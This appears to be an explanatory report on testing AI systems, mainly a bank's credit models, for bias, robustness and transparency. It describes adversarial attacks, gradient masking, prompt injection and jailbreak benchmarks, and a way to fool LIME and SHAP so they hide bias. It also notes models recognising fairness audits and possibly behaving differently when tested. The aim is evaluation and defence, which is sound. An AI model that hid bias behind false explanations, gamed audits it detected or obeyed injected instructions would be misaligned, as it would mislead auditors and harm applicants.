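To test a language model for bias, the tester can vary a trait such as race in the input text and compare the outputs. The method predates language models. In 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported sending employers fictitious applications with names that suggested either a Black or a white applicant. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) follows their design with 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. In medicine, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) presents each case under eight identities (four races and two sexes), stating them outright in one version and only suggesting them through the patient's name in another. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase about the patient's circumstances to an emergency case and checks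 whether the urgency rating changes. Free text gives the tester no decision to compare, so *GenFair* (2025) changes the sensitive attributes in a prompt and compares the tone of the replies.

Pairs also allow a more precise test than two separate groups of applicants. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs and the decision differs in 80 of them. In 60 of these, only the group B version is refused, and in the other 20, only the group A version is. The gap in refusal rates is 4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 6. If the tester compared two unrelated sets of 1,000 applicants with refusal rates around 50%, the interval for the same gap would run from just below 0 to just above 8. The paired interval is narrower because differences between applicants cancel out within a pair. McNemar's test, the standard method here, uses only the pairs with different decisions and checks whether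 they split more unevenly than chance would explain.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used this test on mortgage decisions. They took real applications that US lenders had refused in 2023 for homes in neighbourhoods where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. For each one, they looked for a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level, and made a second version of the application using that neighbourhood's income level and minority share. The applicant's own income, loan and debts stayed the same. This produced 8,373 pairs. Four small open models judged both versions under four sets of instructions, making 267,936 decisions in all.

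With the plain instructions, three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, averaging 12 percentage points across 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. Instructions against bias had mixed effects. Telling this model to disregard the neighbourhood cut its average gap to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

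The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made nearly the same decisions on both versions and would have passed most tests based on approvals. But its reasons for refusing differed. When it refused both versions of a New York pair with a Hispanic neighbourhood, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the white ones. An applicant who is told only "other" doesn't know what to correct or dispute, so a lender that passes on a model's reasons should test the reasons as well as the decisions.

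These effects may be larger or smaller at a real lender. The models had no credit scores, which may have led them to rely more on the neighbourhood, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that lenders are more likely to use larger or proprietary models. Lenders had refused all of the applications, so the refusal rates don't describe mortgage applicants in general. The neighbourhood's income level also changed slightly with its minority share, but the close matching makes this unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

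Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less discrimination with larger models. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. They planned 36 comparisons across ethnic groups, fields and types of question. At the usual 5% level, about two of these would look significant by chance even if no model discriminated. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none was significant. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting rates was −0.2 points, with an interval of −0.5 to 0.2.

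Vohra and Ravikiran also used an equivalence test, with a tolerance of 0.067 positions. They took this figure from a study of charitable aid, in which language models ranking applicants side by side placed one minority group that much lower. Their first interval for hiring, −0.15 to 0.20 positions, was too wide to rule out a penalty of that size. They then collected 12,000 more ranked places, which narrowed the interval to −0.044 to 0.060 and ruled out such a penalty. They set the tolerance before collecting the extra data, but decided to collect the data only after seeing the first result. For lending and emergency care, the test remained too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

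Models can also recognise a paired test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank one profile shown under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the request, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. For the results above, the researchers therefore hid the comparison among candidates of different quality, and the models volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time.

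The mortgage and hiring results are compatible because the models, files and cues all differed. A stated minority percentage is much more conspicuous than a surname. I expect model size matters too, but neither study isolates its effect.

A bank that wants to know whether its own system is fair therefore has to test the model it uses, with the wording and personal details that its real applications contain.

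### Testing the data

A bank can check its data for unfairness before it has a model. ETSI, a European standards body, published formulas for this in *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (May 2026), which defines 18 metrics. Most measure general qualities such as completeness, accuracy and timeliness, some measure privacy, and four bear directly on fairness. ETSI tried three of those four on a well-known dataset of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census. Developers use this dataset to train models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

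| Metric | Formula | Result on the census data |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Categories present / categories required | 5 of 5 racial categories, 100% |
| Label quality | Correct labels / labels checked | 153 of 153, 100% |
| Representation bias | Favourable outcomes in the protected group / in the reference group, as rates | 10.9% of women / 30.6% of men = 0.36 |
| Measurement bias | Average of (recorded value − true value) | Not calculated |

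The two perfect scores mean little. A single record from each racial category would be enough for 100% coverage. For label quality, ETSI checked only that the 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 were labeled as having a high income, and those people make up less than 0.5% of the dataset.

The ratio of 0.36 is far below the four-fifths benchmark that ETSI adopts here. Despite its name, the metric doesn't measure representation. Women make up 33% of the records, against about half of the adult population, and the ratio would be the same if they made up 5%. A low ratio also doesn't show that the data are wrong, because men in 1994 did earn more than women. In the credit example, the ratio of repayment rates is 60/80, or 0.75, so the bank's data would count as biased even if every record were correct. The result is best treated as a warning that a model trained on these data will probably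 learn the difference, and the bank still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Measurement bias would be more informative for the bank, if it calculated the figure separately for each group. If its records understated incomes in group B by €200 a month on average and were correct for group A, the model would underestimate what people in group B can afford. But the bank could discover this only by checking a sample against payslips or tax records. ETSI acknowledges that true values like these are rarely available for public data about people.

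### The draft European standard

ETSI's document is a technical report and binds nobody. The standard that is meant to support the AI Act's rules on bias is prEN 18283, where "pr" marks a draft. European standards bodies opened it for public comment in October 2026. As Napolitano describes it, a provider of a high-risk system would have to:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.
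2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Fix the tolerances before testing.
4. Record all of this in a *bias profile*, which becomes part of the technical documentation.

Article 21 covers more grounds than the German equal treatment act that the Fraunhofer catalogue starts from. The additional grounds include social origin and property, so a lender would have to consider whether its model disadvantages people from poor families as such. The requirement to fix tolerances in advance stops a bank from measuring a gap of 10 points and then deciding that 12 is acceptable.

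The draft also puts the burden of proof on the provider, whose tests must show that the system is acceptable. If the final standard treats confidence intervals the way an equivalence test does, a small sample will no longer help a bank pass. The draft would require tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommend tests of its real-world effects. The bank would therefore have to test the model's decisions, but not whether people in group B end up with fewer loans after staff review those decisions.

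For group B, the bank's profile might list the refusal of people who would repay as the risk, the gap in true positive rates as the metric, and 5 points as the tolerance. With 2,000 applicants and an interval of 6 to 14 points for that gap, the model would fail. The draft accepts that a provider cannot optimise every metric at once, and leaves the choice to the provider. Suppose the bank instead set a tolerance of 12 points and chose predictive parity, which compares precision. The gap in precision is 6.6 points, with an interval of about 3 to 10, so the same model would pass. It would still fail at that tolerance on equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates, because the interval for that gap extends to 14. The bank would have to persuade an authority, through its written justification, that precision was the right metric.

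### Which bias counts

The draft's official scope leaves even more to companies. *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the entry for the draft from the German standards institute DIN, says the scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. On a literal reading, a gap that both companies accept might not count as unwanted. The scope adds that this applies "in the context of the AI Act", which presumably prevents companies from writing a specification that permits discrimination, but it doesn't say where the limit is. Similarly, StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* summarises the companion draft on risk management as requiring objective criteria for acceptable risk without specifying any acceptable level.

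The Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but it contains no test for when a difference between groups counts as such a bias. As McCormack and Bendechache note, providers must also document a system's accuracy for specific groups, but the Act doesn't specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, argues that the Act regulates bias as a technical property and leaves discrimination, a legal judgment, to existing equality law.

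That law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. Paired tests are more relevant to direct discrimination, and comparisons between groups to indirect discrimination. Neither is enough to decide a case, because a court may accept a large gap with a good justification and reject a small one without any.

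Companies and equality bodies can disagree about whether a system is fair, as they did over Facebook's job advertisements. Napolitano reports that in France, women made up 93% of the people who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that its algorithm tries to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. The French equalities regulator nevertheless found the system discriminatory in October 2025, as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had in February.

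## How is robustness tested?

A robust system keeps its performance when its inputs are noisy, unusual or chosen to cause errors. Testers can check this in three ways. Corruption tests damage the inputs in preset ways and measure how much accuracy the system loses. Adversarial tests search for a small change to an input that causes an error. Certification proves that no change up to a given size alters the output. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before it but is harder to apply to large models.

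All three methods assume that the right answer stays the same when the input changes. A slightly blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a loan applicant with slightly less income may be a worse risk. The tester therefore has to limit the changes to ones that shouldn't matter, which for the bank might be rounding, scanning errors or small misstatements by applicants. The bank has to set this limit itself because the European robustness standard is still a draft.

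### Corruption tests

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern for these tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 kinds of object. Each corruption had five levels of severity. Developers should not train a network on these corruptions beforehand, because the test is meant to show how well the network classifies images with kinds of damage that weren't in its training data.

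Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network. For corruption type c, with E as the error rate at each of the five levels,

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

ResNet-50, a later network, averaged 77% over the 15 types. It scored better than AlexNet because it was more accurate on undamaged images, with an error rate of 24% against AlexNet's 44%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted these errors first, the newer networks were no more robust than AlexNet.

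An average score can also hide a large drop caused by one kind of image damage. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models that answer questions about images, using 133 combinations of damage type and severity. On a set of general visual questions, severe darkening lowered the accuracy of nine of the models by 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild "glass blur", which looks less serious to a person, lowered it by 8.1. Most types of damage, when mild, lowered accuracy by a point or less. The worst settings, which included enlarging and warping the image, lowered it by up to 34 points. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 types of damage did at their highest severity.

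Even these figures understate the damage, because a model can answer some multiple-choice questions without the image. One model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 88% with the images and 40% without them, so its worst loss of 26 points was more than half of the 48 points the images added. If the bank's language model reads photographed payslips, the bank should test it on images resized with the same software it uses for real payslips.

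Typing errors are the text equivalent of blur. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that replaces letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, adds or drops letters, and swaps adjacent ones, using the keyboard layout for each of 12 languages. It leaves numbers alone, because changing them could change the right answer. They tested 18 open models. With one typo for every ten words, scores for models from the Qwen family fell from just over 50% to about 45% on reading comprehension, but barely fell on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On mathematics problems, their scores fell from about 40% to 27% with seven typos for every ten words.

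People's typing errors also depend on the software they type with. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most of these studies focus on English and pay little attention to errors specific to Japanese.

### Adversarial tests

A corruption test measures how a model copes with typical damage, but someone who wants to deceive the model will look for the most harmful change. An adversarial test does the same. Let x be an input whose correct class is c, and let g be the model. The *loss* L is a number that rises as the model moves away from the correct answer. The tester looks for an altered input z that solves

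maximise L(g(z), c), subject to ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the largest permitted change. Under the most common way of measuring distance, each input value may change by at most ε. For images, a usual bound is 8/255, meaning that each colour value may shift by 8 steps on a scale of 255, which is hard to see.

The standard search method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD):

1. Start from x, or from a random point within the bound.
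2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each input value.
3. Move every value by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has left the permitted range, move it back to the nearest permitted value (the projection).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to a set number of times, and check whether the model's answer has become wrong.

In the notation of *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), with α as the step size and Π as the projection, each round calculates

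xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))]

Suppose a credit model has two inputs, income a and savings b, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates the score max(0, a + b) − max(0, a − b) − 0.45 and approves the loan if the score is positive. An applicant with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 scores 0.35. Near this point, small changes in income have no effect, while lower savings reduce the score, so the attack lowers savings. If it can lower them by at most ε = 0.2, in steps of 0.1, the score falls to 0.15 and then to −0.05, and the model refuses the loan. With ε = 0.1, the projection undoes the second step, so the score stays at 0.15 and the attack fails.

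A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might have succeeded. Measured *robust accuracy*, the share of test cases the model gets right under attack, is therefore only an upper limit on the true figure. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that PGD runs from different random starting points often reached solutions of similar quality, which offers some reassurance. But similar results aren't reassuring if the search fails from every starting point for the same reason.

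Developers often overestimated the robustness of a defence when they chose and tuned the attacks themselves. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. This does not mean the developers cheated, since even those who tried to follow published testing guidelines overestimated robustness.

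PGD sometimes failed because its step size was badly chosen. In other cases, the model was so confident that the loss became almost flat and the computer rounded the gradient to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. A developer could produce this effect, called *gradient masking*, by multiplying all the model's internal scores by 1,000, which changes none of its decisions. The model would look robust but be as easy to fool as before.

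Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings for the developer to tune. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients cannot stop it. A case counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

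Using a variety of attacks matters because a model can withstand one and fail under another. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports results for a face recognition model with a defence meant to protect its training data. Its accuracy was 88.8% under Square Attack alone, about 1% under each version of PGD, and 0% under the whole suite. Without the defence, the model's accuracy went from 95.8% to 0%.

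RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to published models. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model, in case developers learn to beat AutoAttack without making their models more robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard as it stood in mid-2026. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the top model got 93.6% of unaltered images right and 75.3% under attack, with a bound of 8/255. All 98 models averaged 87.5% and 53.4% respectively. The newest of these models date from 2024, so the leaderboard may no longer reflect the best available defences. The best undefended model gets 99.5% of unaltered images right, so the defences appear to reduce accuracy on these images.

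AutoAttack still gives lower robust accuracy than 100-step PGD on recent models. The difference was 2 to 6 points for eleven ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

However, a good score shows robustness only to the kind of change tested. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a synthesis of earlier research, describes a benchmark that tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

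### Certification by bound propagation

With *bound propagation*, a verifier feeds a range of inputs through the network and calculates the range of possible outputs. In the tiny credit model with ε = 0.1, income lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and savings between 0.3 and 0.5. The sum a + b is then at least 0.8, and the difference a − b is at most 0.4. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05.

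This lower bound is negative, but it doesn't prove that the applicant could be refused, because it assumes a low income in the first term and a high income in the second. The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the income range. If income is between 0.5 and 0.6, the sum is at least 0.8 and the difference at most 0.3, so the score is at least 0.05. If income is between 0.6 and 0.7, the limits are 0.9 and 0.4, and the score is again at least 0.05. This proves that no allowed change can lead to a refusal, which the failed attack could not prove.

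The leading verifiers use formulas instead of plain ranges, so they can account for both terms containing the same income. They then split the problem into cases where necessary, a method called *branch and bound*. Repeated splitting can create so many cases that the verifier runs out of time.

An annual competition tests these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools from 11 teams. The previous year's contest had eight teams (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI coding tool in two months, came second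 with 3,108.

The winner's success rate of 94% doesn't apply to AI models in general, because competitors proposed many of the problems and most of the networks are small by current standards. One well-known set has 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with only 300 neurons each. Some proofs about these networks originally took days, and the competition now allows less than two minutes for each.

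A verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the tools gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so once. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. It also includes problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples to catch faulty tools. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold for the software that runs.

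For CIFAR-10, the gap between ordinary, attacked and certified accuracy looks like this:

| Model | Largest change | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top model on RobustBench | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | None |
| Network trained for certification | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% to 36.8% | 35.5% |
| Network trained for certification | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% to 72.6% | 66.0% |

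The last two rows give ranges for accuracy under a perfect attack, based on figures that Ladner and colleagues report for the certified networks. The verifier left 1.3% of the images undecided at 8/255 and 6.6% at 2/255, and only those images could raise accuracy above the certified figure. So at 8/255 the low certified accuracy reflects the network itself much more than any weakness in the proof. Developers have so far had to accept much less accurate networks to get guarantees at this bound. A better attack could lower the leaderboard's 75.3%, but the certified 35.5% will stand unless the verifier made a mistake.

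### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* avoids analysing the network's internals. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. A small change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the votes stay the same. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote must survive. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the top class with probability p, the answer cannot change within the radius

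R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. (This version treats all other classes as a single rival. The full theorem can give a larger radius.) With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. Here distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so on an image with values from 0 to 1 this would allow a shift of about 16/255 in each of 100 pixels.

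The proof considers the worst network that would still produce the observed probability, p. If someone changes the input by a distance d, the top class keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 0.3 could reduce the probability from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, where another class might be equally likely.

The tester cannot calculate p exactly and has to estimate it from a sample. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the top class, p is at least 0.89 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius to 0.61. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with non-probabilistic guarantees, objects that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. It also objects to the amount of computation, since the network has to run thousands or tens of thousands of times per image.

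Smoothing works with any classifier, however large. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, with a smoothed model whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. More noise extended the radius to 3, but certified accuracy fell to 12% and ordinary accuracy to 44%. The guarantee covers only the smoothed version of a classifier, so a bank that certifies that version also has to use it.

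### Language models and agents

Certification has made less progress with language. In one set of problems in the verification competition, sentences are converted into lists of 30 numbers, and a box is drawn around the rewordings of each sentence. Entrants must then prove that a small network classifies everything in the box correctly. One of the two networks detects when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or a rewording that falls outside the box. For language models themselves, testers rely on rewording inputs, repeating runs and attempting manipulation. Raza and colleagues count the first two under robustness and manipulation under safety, so a high robustness score in their framework doesn't mean that a model resists attack.

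Rewording is a metamorphic test. In the *LLMORPH* experiments described earlier, around 11% of the metamorphic tests revealed real faults, if the failures checked by hand were typical. Average accuracy over several wordings can hide inconsistent answers. A model that gets 90% of questions right in each of five wordings might get the same 90% right every time, or as little as 50% right in all five. A tester should therefore report the share of questions answered correctly in every wording.

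Repeated runs are necessary because a language model's output is normally partly random. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks on average. If every task has a 10% chance of failing on each run, the agent has only a 43% chance of completing a given task eight times in a row. But if it always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, it will complete the other 90% every time. A single run of each task cannot distinguish these cases. Coding tests often report *pass@k*, the share of tasks in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. That measure suits programs that a computer can check before anyone uses them, but not a loan decision that the bank will make only once.

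Repeated runs can also put an upper limit on the rate of rare failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. It would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show a rate below 0.1%. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

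This limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test cases. If the bank runs one payslip 300 times, the result applies only to that payslip. If it runs 30 payslips ten times each, and failures depend mainly on the document, the evidence is closer to that from 30 independent runs, which puts the limit at 9.5%. The bank would also have to repeat the test after an update to the model. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

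The limit also doesn't cover manipulation, because an attacker picks the inputs most likely to cause a failure. In a *prompt injection*, for example, an applicant might hide an instruction in a letter telling the bank's language model to report a higher income. A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules. Testers measure how often the attacker succeeds and how well the system still does its normal work under attack. Talluri cites AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 injection tests. In the original experiments, an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 69% of its tasks without an attack and 45% under attack. The drop reflects lost usefulness, and the attacker's success rate is measured separately.

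As with images, a low success rate may mean only that the attack was weak. Talluri also describes research in which a better search method raised the success rate against one defended language model from 2% to 50%. The number of attempts matters too, because an attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A bank that reports a success rate of 2% should therefore also report how many attempts the testers made and whether they could adapt their attacks to its defences.

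## How is transparency tested?

Transparency can mean disclosing how a system works in general, keeping records of what it did, or explaining individual decisions. A bank may need all three when an applicant complains about being refused credit. It can do one well and another badly, for example by publishing a full description of its credit model but keeping no record of last month's refusals, or by keeping complete records of decisions that nobody can explain.

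| Kind of transparency | What the tester wants to know | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Did the developer publish the information? | A checklist with fixed criteria |
| Records | Can an outsider reconstruct what the system did? | Replaying past decisions from the logs |
| Explanations | Do the stated reasons match what drove the decision, and do they help people? | Removing inputs, and user studies |

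### Disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop foundation models on how much they publish. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), has 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model (data, labour, computing power), 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much computing power the final training run took.

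Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent that searched for material they had missed. Two people then scored every indicator independently. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then respond to its provisional score, and these responses raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

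| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

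The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Part of this fall came from a harder test, because only nine indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that Meta, which lost 29 points, released no technical report for Llama 4.

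Small differences between companies' scores mean little, because the two scorers initially disagreed on about 11 indicators per company and a company can gain several points by arguing for a higher score. The index also measures whether a company publishes information, not whether the information is reassuring. A company that disclosed that it pays its data workers badly would still earn the point for disclosing their pay. A company can also earn a point for information it doesn't have, such as energy use, if it says so and names the supplier that does.

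For the bank, the index is mainly a list of questions to ask the supplier of its language model. The index does not cover the credit model, so the bank would have to check that model against its own list.

### Records

A record is useful if someone who wasn't there can use it to work out what the system did. Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard from May 2026 on the AI Act's logging duty, defines traceability similarly. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

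Under the draft, a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. An event can be a drop in accuracy, a change in security status or data quality, or an expected change that doesn't happen, such as when the bank's payslip reader returns no income. The logs must help identify situations where the system could cause harm or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and the organisation that uses the system.

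The provider decides how much traceability the purpose requires, within limits set by the possible harm. For example, if a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the final standard in May 2027, about six months before the duty starts to apply to credit scoring.

To test its logs, the bank could have an outsider pick 300 past decisions at random, reconstruct each one using only the logged inputs, model version and cut-off, and run it again. If all 300 results matched the original decisions, that would put the failure rate below about 1%, as with 300 failure-free runs in a robustness test. This method doesn't work for the language model that reads payslips, because its output is partly random, so the log has to include that output.

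A successful replay shows that the model would refuse the same applicant again, but not why.

### Do explanations match the model?

Many explanation methods list the inputs that mattered most to a decision. *Fidelity* is how closely such an explanation matches what the model does. A tester can measure it by removing the listed inputs.

Suppose the credit model gives an applicant a 30% chance of repaying, and the explanation names existing debts and a short time in the current job. The tester replaces these two inputs with an average applicant's values and runs the model again. If the estimate rises to 65%, the two inputs made a difference of 35 points. Replacing two inputs picked at random might move it by only 8. The tester can also do the reverse, keeping the two named inputs and replacing all the others. With g as the model and x as the application, the two measurements are

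effect of removal = |g(x) − g(x without the named inputs)|

shortfall = |g(x) − g(x with only the named inputs)|

If an explanation is faithful, removing the inputs it names changes the estimate a lot, and keeping only those inputs changes it little. If the estimate were 34% with only debts and time in the job, it would fall 4 points short of the original, so those two inputs would account for nearly the whole result.

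This test can fail when either of two inputs is enough to produce the same decision. Suppose a model refuses anyone with high debts or missed payments, and an applicant has both. Replacing only the debts doesn't change the decision, because the missed payments still lead to a refusal, and replacing only the missed payments fails for the same reason. A tester who replaces one input at a time would conclude that neither matters. Replacing inputs in groups solves this, but 20 inputs form more than a million possible groups. Replacing inputs can also create applicants unlike anyone in the training data, and the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

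A check that takes less work tests whether an explanation method depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a study of methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a classification. The researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. An explanation of what the network learned should then look completely different. With some methods, including guided backpropagation, the highlighted image stayed much the same, because the method was largely tracing edges in the picture. Other methods, such as plain gradients, passed.

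The bank can run the same check on its credit model. If the explanation method still gives "income too low" as the main reason after the bank randomizes the model's weights, the method is useless. A method that passes may still give wrong explanations, since the check shows only that they depend on the model in some way.

### Do explanations help people?

Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. User studies usually measure whether people can predict what the model will do or notice when it is wrong.

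Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues measured both in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), using experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Most had help from a model, which used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some saw how the model calculated its price and others saw only the result. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

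People who could see how the two-feature model calculated its predictions were best at guessing them, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the calculation also made people worse at correcting the model when it badly mispriced an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause.

So a bank that tested only whether its staff could predict the model's decisions would have chosen the display that made them worse at catching errors. If the staff's job is to review refusals, the bank should plant some wrong refusals among the real ones and compare how many the staff catch with and without explanations.

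### Explanations that hide bias

A developer can also build a model to produce misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP are widely used methods that make many altered copies of an application, run the model on each, and work out which inputs affect the output. The altered copies often look unlike real applications, and a dishonest developer can exploit this with a model in three parts:

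1. A detector judges whether an application is real or an altered copy.
2. If it looks real, a biased rule decides, for example by refusing everyone in group B.
3. If it looks altered, a harmless rule decides, for example by refusing people with low savings.

LIME's samples then mostly trigger the harmless rule, so its explanation gives savings as the reason. Slack and colleagues built such models from data on criminal defendants, crime rates and German borrowers. The models' hidden rules depended on race or gender, but the explanations often cited irrelevant features instead.

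The removal test may confirm the false explanation. For example, the biased rule refuses an applicant from group B with low savings. The tester replaces the savings with an average amount, the detector recognises that the application was altered, and the harmless rule approves it. The decision changed when the savings did, so the explanation appears faithful. A paired test that changes only the group can also miss the bias. The biased rule refuses the original application, and the harmless rule refuses the altered one for low savings, so the decision stays the same.

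The biased rule still has to act on real applicants to do harm, so comparing approval rates between groups on real decisions would expose it. Inspecting the code might also expose it. The detector would also be less reliable if the altered applications closely resembled real ones. A bank could avoid explanation methods by using a model simple enough to read directly, though such a model might be less accurate.

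### Does a language model's reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text may leave out some of what influenced the answer, even though it looks like an explanation.

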